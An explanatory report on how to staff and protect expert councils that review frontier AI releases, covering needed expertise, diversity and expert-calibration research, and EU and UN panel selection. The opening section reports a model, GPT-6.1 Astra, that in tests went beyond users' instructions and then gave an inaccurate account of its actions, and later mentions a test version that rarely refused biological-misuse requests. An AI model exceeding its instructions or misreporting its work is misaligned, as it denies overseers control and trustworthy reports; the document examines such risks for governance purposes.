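# Choosing and protecting an expert council that reviews advanced technology decisions

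## What an expert review council does

An expert review council is a standing group of specialists who examine high-stakes technical decisions that other people make. Medicine, nuclear power and biotechnology have long had such councils, and companies and governments have more recently set them up for artificial intelligence. Some councils only write reports on the evidence, while others can block the decision they are reviewing.

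Releasing a frontier AI model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, is a decision of this kind. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done, the news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had both set that bar and judged whether the model met it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) thought the decision looked right but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether the public gets its potentially dangerous product.

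The developer of a model knows more about it than anyone else, because its staff trained the system, ran the tests and kept the logs. Nobody can judge the model well without that information, but the developer also has the strongest reason to interpret it favorably, since it gains the most from approval, both in revenue and in its standing against competitors. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) warns that commercial pressure can lead companies to cut corners on safety, and notes that Google announced after OpenAI released ChatGPT that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. Developers can get this right, as the developer of GPT-6.1 Astra did when it decided against its own short-term interest, but an outsider has no good way to tell a company that kept a strict standard from one that quietly lowered it.

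The people with formal authority over the decision have the same problem. A company's directors mostly work part-time and rely on what management tells them, which is why Schuett and his co-authors think they need an independent ally. A regulator with a small technical staff is not in a much better position.

Outside experts can help with this, and a later OpenAI model gives a modest example. SecureBio, a group that assesses whether AI systems could help someone misuse biology, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early test version that ran without the separate filters for dangerous biology and rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused them all. The fault was less serious than it might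 seem, because the versions with full safeguards refused throughout. Still, OpenAI corrected it only after SecureBio pointed it out. SecureBio's role ended with its final report, four days before the release, whereas a council has a standing role in the decision.

### The parties, the charter and two ways to go wrong

The *reviewed party* is the company, laboratory or agency whose system or decision the council examines. For GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have been OpenAI. The *appointing authority* is the person or body with the legal power to name the council's members, such as a minister, a legislature or a company's board. The *charter* is the founding document that sets the council's task, powers, membership and procedure. A council is *advisory* if its charter lets the decision-maker reject its opinion, and *binding* if the reviewed party must follow its decision.

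*Corruption* is the use of a council seat for private gain, such as taking a bribe for a vote. *Capture* is a lasting shift in the council's judgements away from its public task and towards the interests of a reviewed party or an appointing authority. It can happen without bribes, and often without bad faith. If one company supplies all the documents a council reads, pays its fees and is the most likely future employer of half its members, then after some years the members may ask gentler questions, and each would sincerely deny it. An official who appoints only people likely to agree with him gets a similar result faster.

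Capture is harder to detect than a payment, which investigators can trace. To show capture, someone has to compare a series of the council's judgements with those that independent people would have given on the same evidence, and for most councils no such comparison exists.

### Three kinds of council

Councils differ most in what they produce. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, summarises evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report. It sets no rules and prescribes no policy, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The 60-expert scientific panel under the EU's AI Act advises a regulator. The European Commission says the panel's tasks include alerting the EU's AI Office to systemic risks and advising on how to evaluate general-purpose models. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly consults committees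 of outside specialists on new medicines, and may decline their advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, can stop decisions, including the release of a model, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A panel that summarises evidence writes for a large audience with no specific recipient in mind. Governments may study the UN report or ignore it, and none has to reply to the panel. An advisory panel is closer to decisions. The EU panel, for example, held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people had lost control of models, and the AI Office may have to act on that subject. A committee with a veto is closer still, and its members probably face more pressure, because a company gains far more from a favourable vote on its own product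 than from a favourable paragraph in an annual survey.

Advice and binding decisions differ legally, but the difference is smaller in practice than on paper. Schuett and colleagues point out that members of an advisory board can publish their opinion or resign in protest, and that employees may take their side. They also note that if a company defies a board whose decisions bind it by contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract; the board cannot physically keep a model off the market.

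### Technical questions and value questions

Deciding whether to release a new model requires answering a technical question, such as how likely the model is to help someone break into a hospital's computers and how much harm would follow. It also requires answering the value question of whether the public should bear that risk for the sake of what the model offers. People often ask experts to answer both at once.

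Experts have special authority on the technical question because it has a right answer, and training makes them more likely to find it. Someone who has spent ten years studying computer intrusions will usually estimate the danger better than a layperson, and later events can show either of them to be wrong. Experts have no such authority on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose all nine members of a council put the chance that a model causes a serious accident within a year at 1 in 200. Five would release it anyway because it would speed up medical research, and four would not. More tests could not settle their dispute, since they already agree on what the tests show. They disagree about how to weigh the harms and benefits, and a doctorate in computer science doesn't give anyone's judgment on that more standing than the judgment of the people who would get hurt.

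Schuett and colleagues define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, both of which have to be estimated. They treat the acceptable level of risk as a separate, normative threshold that is extremely difficult to define. They add that AI companies are often remote from the people their systems affect most.

American rules for research on human subjects offer an older way of handling the split. A review board at a university or hospital must approve a study before it starts. One condition is that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, which is a value judgement. Jordan (2019) explains in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* that the board must have at least five members of varying backgrounds, including a community representative with no tie to the institution. The rules therefore do not let scientists alone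 decide what risk is acceptable. However, a single outsider may have limited influence, since the other members can outvote her.

The two questions overlap more than the hospital example suggests, because a council has to decide how much evidence is enough. If it requires near certainty that a model is safe, it will hold back harmless models, but if it objects only when it is nearly certain of danger, it will let some dangerous ones through. Which mistake is worse depends on what one cares about, so even a technical finding that the safeguards are adequate rests partly on a value judgement.

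Companies' own risk thresholds also combine technical estimates with a value judgment. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI explains that it estimates, partly with the help of outside experts, the severity and probability of harm from sources such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Those estimates are technical, but the limit above which the company will not release a model is a decision, made in advance, about how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee may halt a release even where the thresholds would permit it, so a few directors can decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

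A council should therefore probably state its estimate of the risk separately from its view of how much risk is acceptable, so that a reader can accept the estimate and reject the view. A legislature could go further and write the acceptable level into the charter, leaving the council to judge only whether a given system stays below it. This would suit the limits of expert authority fairly well, but it requires measuring the risk with reasonable precision, which remains very hard for the most advanced AI systems.

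### The five design questions

For years, people called for AI review boards without saying how to design one. Jordan made this complaint in 2019 and asked whether one board should cover all AI research, whether it should be local, national or international, and whether it should have the power to stop work. An early paper written for AI companies, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), discusses the "ethics board", meaning any collective body intended to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. This category is broader than a review council, but the paper's five questions apply to review councils with little change.

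According to Schuett and colleagues, a board could advise the directors, oversee model releases and research publications, support risk assessments, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret the company's ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. They consider the release decision one of the most important points to intervene. They also warn that adding a reviewer may make other teams check less carefully, because those teams assume the board will catch what they miss.

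A review board can be legally external or internal to the company. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract can oblige the company to follow its decisions. Its members are freer to put the public first, but they are slow to learn how the company works and depend largely on what it chooses to share. An internal board consists of employees, who can ask colleagues for information, but management can disband it at any time and its members risk their careers by objecting. The paper predicts that few companies would accept a strong external board because it would take power away from them.

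The third question is membership, including how people join and leave, how many members there should be, what they should know, how much time they give and whether they are paid. The fourth is how the board votes and whether the company must obey its decisions. Even procedural details can matter a good deal here. If the rules require too many members to be present, or too large a majority, the board may be unable to adopt anything, and the company carries on as before.

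The last question is about the council's resources, including money, information and access to outside help. Information is probably the hardest to get. A company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, even without meaning to. Schuett and colleagues advise boards to use several sources and check them against each other.

Two of the boards in the paper had failed before it was published. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, after protests over some of its appointees. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an eleven-member board that lasted three years. Nine members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Axon later created a different council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. Meta's Oversight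 Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, was still operating in 2023, as were Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee and the review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Of these bodies, only Meta's could make binding decisions, and those concerned posts rather than the release of AI systems.

Two failures are weak evidence for general rules, but they show different faults. The choice of members ended Google's council before it had done any work. Axon's members had served for three years, and the company could still announce a major product without asking them.

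The paper lists design options and gives arguments about them, but it does not measure whether any design reduces harm. It concludes that no single design fits every company and that a board is at best one more layer of defence. It also leaves open who should oversee a powerful board. The framework is further limited because it is written for companies, and a company that sets up its own board often both appoints the members and is reviewed by them. Where a government appoints the members, it could also capture the board, and advice written for companies offers little protection against that.

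The rest of this report covers the parts of a council in roughly the order a founder would meet them. It starts with expertise, since nobody can choose members before knowing what they must understand. It then covers how members are selected and removed, followed by their conflicts of interest, pay and funding. Next are the course of a review, from submission to written opinion, and the vote, including the power to stop a decision. Readers need to understand these parts to see where pressure falls, so the report then discusses pressure from companies under review and from the officials who appoint members. The rules for changing the charter and reopening old decisions follow, because anyone who loses a vote may try to change the rules instead. The last section covers the strength of the evidence for each design choice.

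## Which kinds of expertise the council needs

A founder can decide which experts a council needs by starting from the decisions it will make. For each decision, the founder lists the ways the system could cause harm, the evidence that would show how likely and how bad each harm is, and the expertise needed to judge that evidence. The founder can then compare this list with the candidates to see which subjects nobody covers and which only one person covers.

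Suppose a nine-member council will review the release of frontier AI models. Its founder has provisionally picked four machine-learning researchers, two of whom test models for dangerous behaviour, plus an expert on hacking, a statistician, a lawyer, an ethicist and a former telecoms regulator. The table checks this proposed membership against seven possible harms.

| Possible harm | Evidence | Competence needed | Who on the draft council has it |
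|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone make a biological weapon | Refusal tests; trials comparing novices with and without the model | Biosecurity; statistics | Biosecurity: nobody. Statistics: one |
| The model helps someone break into computer systems | Exercises on practice networks; reports of real attacks | Offensive security | One |
| Someone steals the model | Audits of the company's defences; intrusion records | Defensive security | The same one |
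| The model exceeds its instructions or hides what it did | Tests for deception; logs of its actions | Model evaluation | Two |
| The model manipulates users or makes them dependent | Trials with users; usage data | Human factors; statistics | Human factors: nobody. Statistics: one |
| The model treats groups unequally or infringes rights | Error rates by group; complaints | Law; statistics | One of each |
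| Safeguards fail after release | Incident reports; plans for withdrawing the model | Human factors; security | Human factors: nobody. Security: one |

None of these nine people could tell whether a model gives real help to someone growing a pathogen. None of them studies human factors either, meaning how people use equipment and where they go wrong with it. Three rows depend on a single security expert, who may fall ill or have to withdraw over a conflict of interest, and three depend on a single statistician. The former regulator and two of the machine-learning researchers do not appear in the last column. Neither does the ethicist, but she is there for the value question of how much risk is acceptable.

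The founder could give the three idle seats to a biosecurity specialist, a human-factors specialist and a second security expert, and make sure one of the two model evaluators is also a good statistician. The council would still have nine members. The method covers only harms that somebody thought to list, so the council should redo the table when systems change or an unexpected accident occurs.

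### What the EU and the UN looked for

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) lists eight areas of expertise for the EU's 60-member AI panel:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, tend to do and cause, including "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps a person with a task;
- methods of risk assessment, such as risk modelling and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough);
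- technical safeguards and company procedures, from filters and watermarks to internal audits and incident response;
- misuse and deployment risks, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, manipulation, loss of control, discrimination and threats to public health;
- the use of models in cyberattacks;
- the developer's own security against theft, leaks or a model copying itself out;
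- emergent risks, such as deceptive behaviour, self-replication and conflict between AI systems;
- measuring the computing power that goes into training a model.

Most of this matches the table, including the split between attacks made with a model and theft of the model. The table has no row for computing power. The EU panel probably needs that expertise because it also advises on which models count as posing a systemic risk, and regulators use training compute as a rough sign of that risk. Statistics is not a separate area, and human factors comes in mainly through manipulation.

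The fourth area is so broad that specialists in discrimination and specialists in nerve agents both qualify under it. Candidates have to show expertise in only one area, so the Commission could fill all eight areas without appointing a biologist. That is unlikely with 60 seats, but it could easily happen on a council of nine that copied the list.

The UN panel has a different mix of expertise. The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives short biographies of its 40 members, most of whom are computer scientists. The others include a journalist, a philosopher of technology, two physicists, a former chief economist of a sovereign wealth fund and an expert on children's rights online. Several members study how people interact with computers. The biographies mention cybersecurity once, as one of three fields in which a member applies machine learning, and don't mention biosecurity or law. Each biography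 is only a few dozen words long, so members may know much more than they list. The gaps also matter less for a panel that summarises published research than for a council that decides on a release and would have to judge unpublished tests of weapons-related abilities within weeks.

### Permanent seats and experts on call

A company tells the council that its new model refused all 100 times testers asked it for help with a biological weapon. Specialists would find different faults in this result.

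The evaluator asks how hard the testers tried. If they made only plain, undisguised requests in English, the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user, and the model may also have detected that it was being tested. The statistician points out that a model that fails 3 per cent of the time would still pass 100 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts, and would fail about 30,000 times in a million requests. The security expert notes that refusals matter only while the company keeps control of the model, since a thief could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing. The biologist notices that the questions covered textbook facts, whereas would-be attackers usually get stuck on practical laboratory work.

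The human-factors specialist looks at what happens to doubtful requests. If the filter passes them to an employee with 20 seconds for each, that employee will soon approve whatever the software recommends. The lawyer finds that the company promised to keep the filter on for its own website but not for businesses that buy access to the model. The ethicist asks who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable, and whether the people who would bear it had any say.

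A skill deserves a permanent seat if the council needs it to notice a problem. Weak tests, small samples and poor security can spoil almost any submission, and a member who cannot recognise them won't know to ask for help. So evaluation, statistics, security and human factors should have permanent seats, and so should biosecurity as long as biological misuse is among the worst outcomes. The council can call in an expert when it already knows what to ask, such as whether a model could disrupt a particular type of power grid or how a contract would hold up under Brazilian law. General legal and ethical competence probably still needs a seat, and Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from both.

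Existing bodies mix the two arrangements. Microsoft's AI ethics committee regularly invites engineers to its working groups, and the secretariat of the EU panel handles the panel's requests for additional expertise. Schuett and colleagues suggest inviting someone from a company's safety team to help interpret an outside audit. The council would get a well-informed answer quickly, but from the party under review, so it needs a member who can check that answer. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends reserving some seats for specialists in particular subjects and giving others to generalists, who would combine the findings into one report.

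In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025), Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wrote that earlier EU expert groups had consisted only of AI generalists, with mixed results. He wanted people who had tested advanced models from outside the companies that build them, and he also asked for members in their twenties and thirties who would do the work themselves. Schuett and colleagues write that junior people often do the actual work, but that senior people find it easier to get information and influence decisions, which matters most for a council that can only advise.

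### Can a diverse group beat a group of the best?

In the example above, the founder dropped two machine-learning researchers who may have been more distinguished than the people who replaced them. A well-known theorem seems to support that choice. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a problem as a finite set X of possible solutions. A function V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and exactly one solution, x*, has the value 1. A problem solver is a function φ that takes a starting solution x to φ(x), the point where that solver's search stops. The theorem has these conditions:

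- Solvers never make a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and searching again from the stopping point changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult: every solver misses x* from at least one starting point.
- The pool is diverse: for every solution except x*, some solver can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average result than all the others.

A group searches until none of its members can improve the solution. Solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. With probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N larger than N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers does better than a group made up of the best N₁ of N solvers drawn the same way. When N is large enough, the best N₁ solvers are all alike and get stuck in the same places.

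*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of this. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 can move from a to b and from c to d. Solver 2 can move only from b to c, and solver 3 only from a to b. If all starting points are equally likely, solver 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. Two copies of solver 1 still get stuck at b, but solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d because solver 2 can move from b to c.

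Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a ring of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56, while groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53. With groups of 20, the gap shrank to about one point.

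The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued in 2014 that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because a solver can then move between equally good solutions without making progress. Once that is fixed, the theorem's conditions already guarantee that the whole pool working together finds x* and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't. Thompson gives an example in which each roll of a die picks one of six solvers. Fifty rolls form a random group, which will almost certainly include all six. The best 50 picks from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver. The random group does better, but it contains the best solver as well as the other five. An employer cannot choose 50 people from six applicants, and 50 real people would not all get stuck at exactly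 the same place.

She reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. The groups she built with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity did worse than the median random group.

Page replied in a statement printed with The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, accepting that the paper had left out the assumption about equal values. He called this a technicality because such ties have probability zero when values are random. He said the theorem's conditions were strong because it describes a case where the random group always wins, and that the simulations suggested it often wins outside those conditions too. He also wrote that a group's potential depends on both ability and diversity, which is a much weaker claim than the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

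In *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. But they found that the "best" solvers were mostly lucky, because a real expert should do well on new problems of the same type, and these solvers' scores on one random ring had a correlation of only 0.16 with their scores on another. When Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values, the correlation rose above 0.95. Beyond a modest level of smoothness, the groups of the best solvers narrowly won. Random groups took the lead again when the pool included a wider range of step lengths. When all members searched at once from the best point anyone had found, groups that mixed experts with random solvers did better than groups of only one type, and those with three or four experts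 out of nine did best.

Grim and colleagues also disagree with Thompson about randomness, because their maximally diverse groups beat random ones. The two findings may be compatible. Hong and Page's measure treats two problem-solvers who use the same three steps in a different order as completely different, while Grim and colleagues avoided repeating any step length, which gave the group more distinct steps to try. If this explains the results, maximally diverse groups do better because they cover more methods.

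*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more sceptically that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when. People still cite the theorem with fewer qualifications. For example, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) presents it as a proof that diverse groups facing a sufficiently difficult problem "can be expected to outperform expert groups".

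The theorem cannot apply to a vote between releasing a model and holding it back. With only two options, the diversity condition requires a solver who moves from the wrong option to the right one. That solver also stays at the right option if she starts there, so she always finds it. But the theorem requires that every solver sometimes fails. It also assumes that everyone ranks the solutions the same way, so it doesn't cover disputes over values.

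In *DeliChess* (2026), people solved chess puzzles alone and then in groups. Groups gained more from discussion when the quality of their members' first answers varied more (a correlation of about 0.3), but variety in the moves themselves had no measurable effect. Groups adopted the best move in 52 cases where only a minority had chosen it at first, but settled on a different move in 60 cases where at least one member had started with the best one. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a similar trade-off in groups of AI models, where mixing different models raised the average gain but made the group more likely to lose its best member's answer.

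This is a better reason than the theorem for a council to vary its expertise. But a lone biologist who is right may fail to persuade eight colleagues who can't follow her argument. A second member who knows enough biology to recognise a good point would help, so some overlap in expertise is worth accepting.

### Measuring who is accurate

Within each field, the founder still has to find people with good judgement, and fame is a poor guide to it. Roger Cooke, who studies expert judgement, wrote in *Resources* that how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status. He proposes testing experts instead, an approach known as Cooke's method or the classical model.

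Experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. They give ranges as well as single estimates. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* describes one version, in which they give a middle estimate, a range they are 50 per cent sure contains the answer and a range they are 90 per cent sure contains it. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent ranges should contain about 18 of the true answers. An expert whose ranges contain only ten is badly overconfident.

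The calibration score C is a p-value, roughly the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do this badly by chance. Experts could protect that score by giving very wide ranges, so a second score, I, is higher for narrower ones. An expert's weight is C × I, or zero if C falls below a cut-off. The organisers use these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions they need answered. The World Health Organization used this method to estimate the sources of foodborne disease, as *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains.

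In an early comparison of 45 studies, Cooke's method scored higher than weighting all experts equally in 44, and in 27 of those it also scored higher than the single best expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison favoured the method, because it used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Across 62 studies, later researchers used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, and *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* cites the results as evidence for the method.

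Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed newer data from 530 experts and 580 questions. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved on a simple average of their middle estimates by 46 per cent, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from asking people how uncertain they were, which is much easier than ranking them. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found errors in single estimates so extreme that averaging more experts may not make the result any more stable.

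The ranking is unreliable when there are few questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection that ten questions are not enough, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions make the ranking less reliable still, because one misunderstanding can affect several answers. In the simulations of *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026), with eight experts and 20 related questions, the usual score gave about a quarter of one group of well-calibrated experts a calibration below 0.05, compared with 9 per cent under a corrected score. Performance weights still cut errors on new questions by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. However, the version that optimises the weights gave nearly all the weight to one or two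 experts and gained little or nothing.

A founder could make limited use of this, for example by asking candidates to predict, with ranges, how existing models scored on tests the candidates have not seen. That would expose gross overconfidence, but it would not reliably separate the second-best candidate from the fifth. It would also reveal little about how well candidates judge the risk of rare disasters, because nobody has the correct answers to compare with their estimates. Once the council is running, members should give ranges with all their estimates. Giving most of the influence to one or two high scorers would be a mistake, because it would weaken the council's coverage of subjects and make it easier to pressure.

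### Lay members and stakeholders

The best argument for lay members, people with no professional background in the technology, is that calibration tests cannot settle the value question. Schuett and colleagues add the practical argument that people with varied backgrounds are more likely to spot a risk nobody has seen before. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

Critics can object that laypeople cannot check the evidence and will follow whichever expert sounds most confident. That is a serious worry about technical findings, but less so about acceptable risk, provided the experts give their estimate in terms an outsider can follow. A layperson can have a view on whether to accept a risk of 1 in 200 without knowing how testers obtained the figure. A harder problem is that two or three people cannot represent a whole population, and after some years on the council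 they may come to think much like the specialists around them. The simulations with mixed groups don't settle the matter, because even their non-experts were competent searchers who never made a solution worse.

Stakeholders are people or organisations with something to gain or lose, such as a nurses' union, a patients' group or an AI developer. They often know things the experts don't; nurses, for example, can say whether staff on a busy ward check an AI system's suggestions. But a stakeholder's delegate usually arrives with a position to defend, and a vote gives her something to bargain with. The founder would also have to decide which groups get a seat, and those left out would have reason to complain.

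Morse and colleagues propose a way around this for a UN panel. Independent experts would write the report, while separate advisory councils for industry and civil society would meet at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Either advisory council could add a footnote to the final report if its members all agreed. The EU panel may hold hearings with outside stakeholders and must publish their conclusions. Both arrangements let the experts learn from stakeholders without giving stakeholders a vote. But the experts can still ignore what they hear, so the expert council should have to answer the main objections in writing.

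A council that decides on releases should probably give full seats to a few lay members and hold hearings for stakeholders. A council that only estimates risks has less need for lay members because someone else makes the value judgments.

### How many members

The AI ethics boards that Schuett and colleagues list range from 7 members, in the British branch of Axon's second council, to 22, on Meta's Oversight Board. Google's short-lived council had 8 members, Axon's first board 11 and Microsoft's committee 20. The UN and EU panels are much larger, with 40 and 60 members, but they don't vote on individual products. For a given opinion, the EU panel's secretariat can appoint one member to lead and a few others to contribute.

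Larger boards can take more cases, review them in more detail, and cover more fields. Schuett and colleagues note that in smaller boards, discussion is easier and members get to know each other better, but one member's conflict of interest has a larger effect. The scarcity of qualified people also limits a board's size.

The subjects a council must cover are a more useful starting point for choosing its size than the average size of existing boards. The revised council in the example had nine experts, with two evaluators, two security specialists, and one each for statistics, biosecurity, human factors, law and ethics. Two lay members would bring it to eleven. If it had only seven members, it would have to drop a subject or leave security to one person again. A council of 20 could have a second person in every field, but each member would have less time to speak and perhaps less reason to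 read the whole file.

Schuett and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a board should grow with its workload. A busy council could split its cases among committees, but each committee would need its own evaluator, statistician and security expert, so the supply of the scarcest specialists limits how far the council can grow.

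## How members are chosen, replaced and removed

Once a founder knows which subjects the council must cover, somebody has to write the selection criteria, nominate candidates, screen them and appoint members. The charter must also set how long members serve and who can remove them. Each of these powers can shape a council by itself. If an official must fill nine seats from a list of ten names, whoever wrote the list has far more influence than the official.

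Three AI bodies divided these powers in different ways:

| Power | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | Google's 2019 council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | European Commission, with member states' approval | General Assembly | Google |
| Nominating | Open call | Open call; governments could also nominate | Google |
| Screening | Commission | Three UN bodies | Google |
| Appointing | Commission | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Google |
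| Length of term | Two years, renewable | Three years | Rest of 2019 |
| Removing | Commission, on listed grounds | No rule | No rule announced |

### The EU panel and its national quotas

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how to fill the EU panel that the AI Act created. The panel may have at most 60 members. It should have at least one and no more than three nationals from each of 30 countries (the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The European Commission may leave a country out if no applicant from there meets the criteria, or if including one would leave a gap in the panel's expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from the 30 countries, so a panel of 60 has room for up to 12 people from elsewhere. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the under-represented gender.

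The Commission opened its call for candidates in June 2025 and closed it on 14 September. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and they could not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. They sent a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. They could also attach a statement from a public authority in their own country vouching for their expertise, which gave governments an informal way to back someone. The Commission chose from hundreds of applicants and announced the result on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, more than eight months after the deadline.

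By then the national quotas had drawn criticism. Zenner wrote that governments could insist on them because the regulation needed their approval. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to deal with the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use its exceptions freely, and ideally to ignore nationality and look for the best people in Europe and abroad.

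The Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) defended the minimum of one seat per country when the regulation was still a draft. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, argued that the minimum was fair and would keep a few states from dominating, while leaving about half the seats open. Quotas could also have practical value, because national authorities can ask the panel for help enforcing the AI Act. A member who knows a country's regulators and speaks their language may be more useful to them than a more distinguished expert who doesn't.

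The Commission might well have chosen different members without the quotas, since its list is at or near many of their limits. Every EU country has at least one member, seven countries have the maximum of three, and only Liechtenstein has none. Forty-nine members come from the 30 countries, one more than the required minimum, and the other 11 include two each from Canada, the United States and Britain. Nobody outside can check whether stronger candidates lost out, because the regulation requires the publication of names and CVs only for those appointed. The panel includes outside testers of the kind Zenner asked for, such as Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave.

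A panel of 60 can probably work well under the quotas, because the Commission assigns each task to a small team and can pass over members who lack the right skills, although those members still vote. The quotas would be too restrictive for a nine-member council that decides on releases, since it would struggle to cover its subjects even if it could choose anyone in the world.

Candidates who met the criteria but did not get a seat went onto a reserve list valid for the panel's two-year term. If the Commission dismisses a member, it appoints a replacement from this list or, where necessary, opens a new call. The Future of Life Institute had argued for a new call every time, because the list would leave out people who had been busy in 2025 or had gained their experience since. That worry is reasonable in AI, but a new call could leave a seat empty for months. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority,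 used a reserve list when a member of its panel on food additives resigned. The AI panel's list has one easily fixed weakness, which is that the regulation does not rank the names. The Commission can therefore pick whichever replacement it prefers, as long as it aims to preserve the panel's expertise and balance.

The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel can only recommend candidates for these posts, and the European Commission makes the appointments. At least one other Commission expert group elects its chair outright. The choice of chair matters because the Commission consults the chair when deciding which members will work on a task.

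### The UN panel and its single list

Governments argued about the independence of the UN's AI panel before it existed. A bloc of 134 developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written by a former negotiator for the bloc. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel that might let governments influence the panel.

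The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, adopted by consensus in August 2025, let governments nominate people. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to give those nominations "due consideration" but did not have to accept them. He would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve.

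The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, asked for an application form and a CV of at most three pages, both in English, and offered no pay. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. According to the *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres submitted his 40 names on 4 February 2026 (CGTN, 2026), and the General Assembly voted eight days later.

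The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2 in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected mainly to the panel itself, which she called an overreach of the UN's mandate. She also said that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies, and complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, AP reported.

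The complaint about transparency has some basis. The UN published its criteria at the start and the 40 names at the end, but neither Guterres's statement nor the UN's FAQ explains how the three bodies scored 2,600 candidates or who chose the final 40. The list shows no obvious bias against the United States, which, like China, has the maximum of two members. The Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries, had also called for a transparent process. It supported the list, praised its geographical breadth and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

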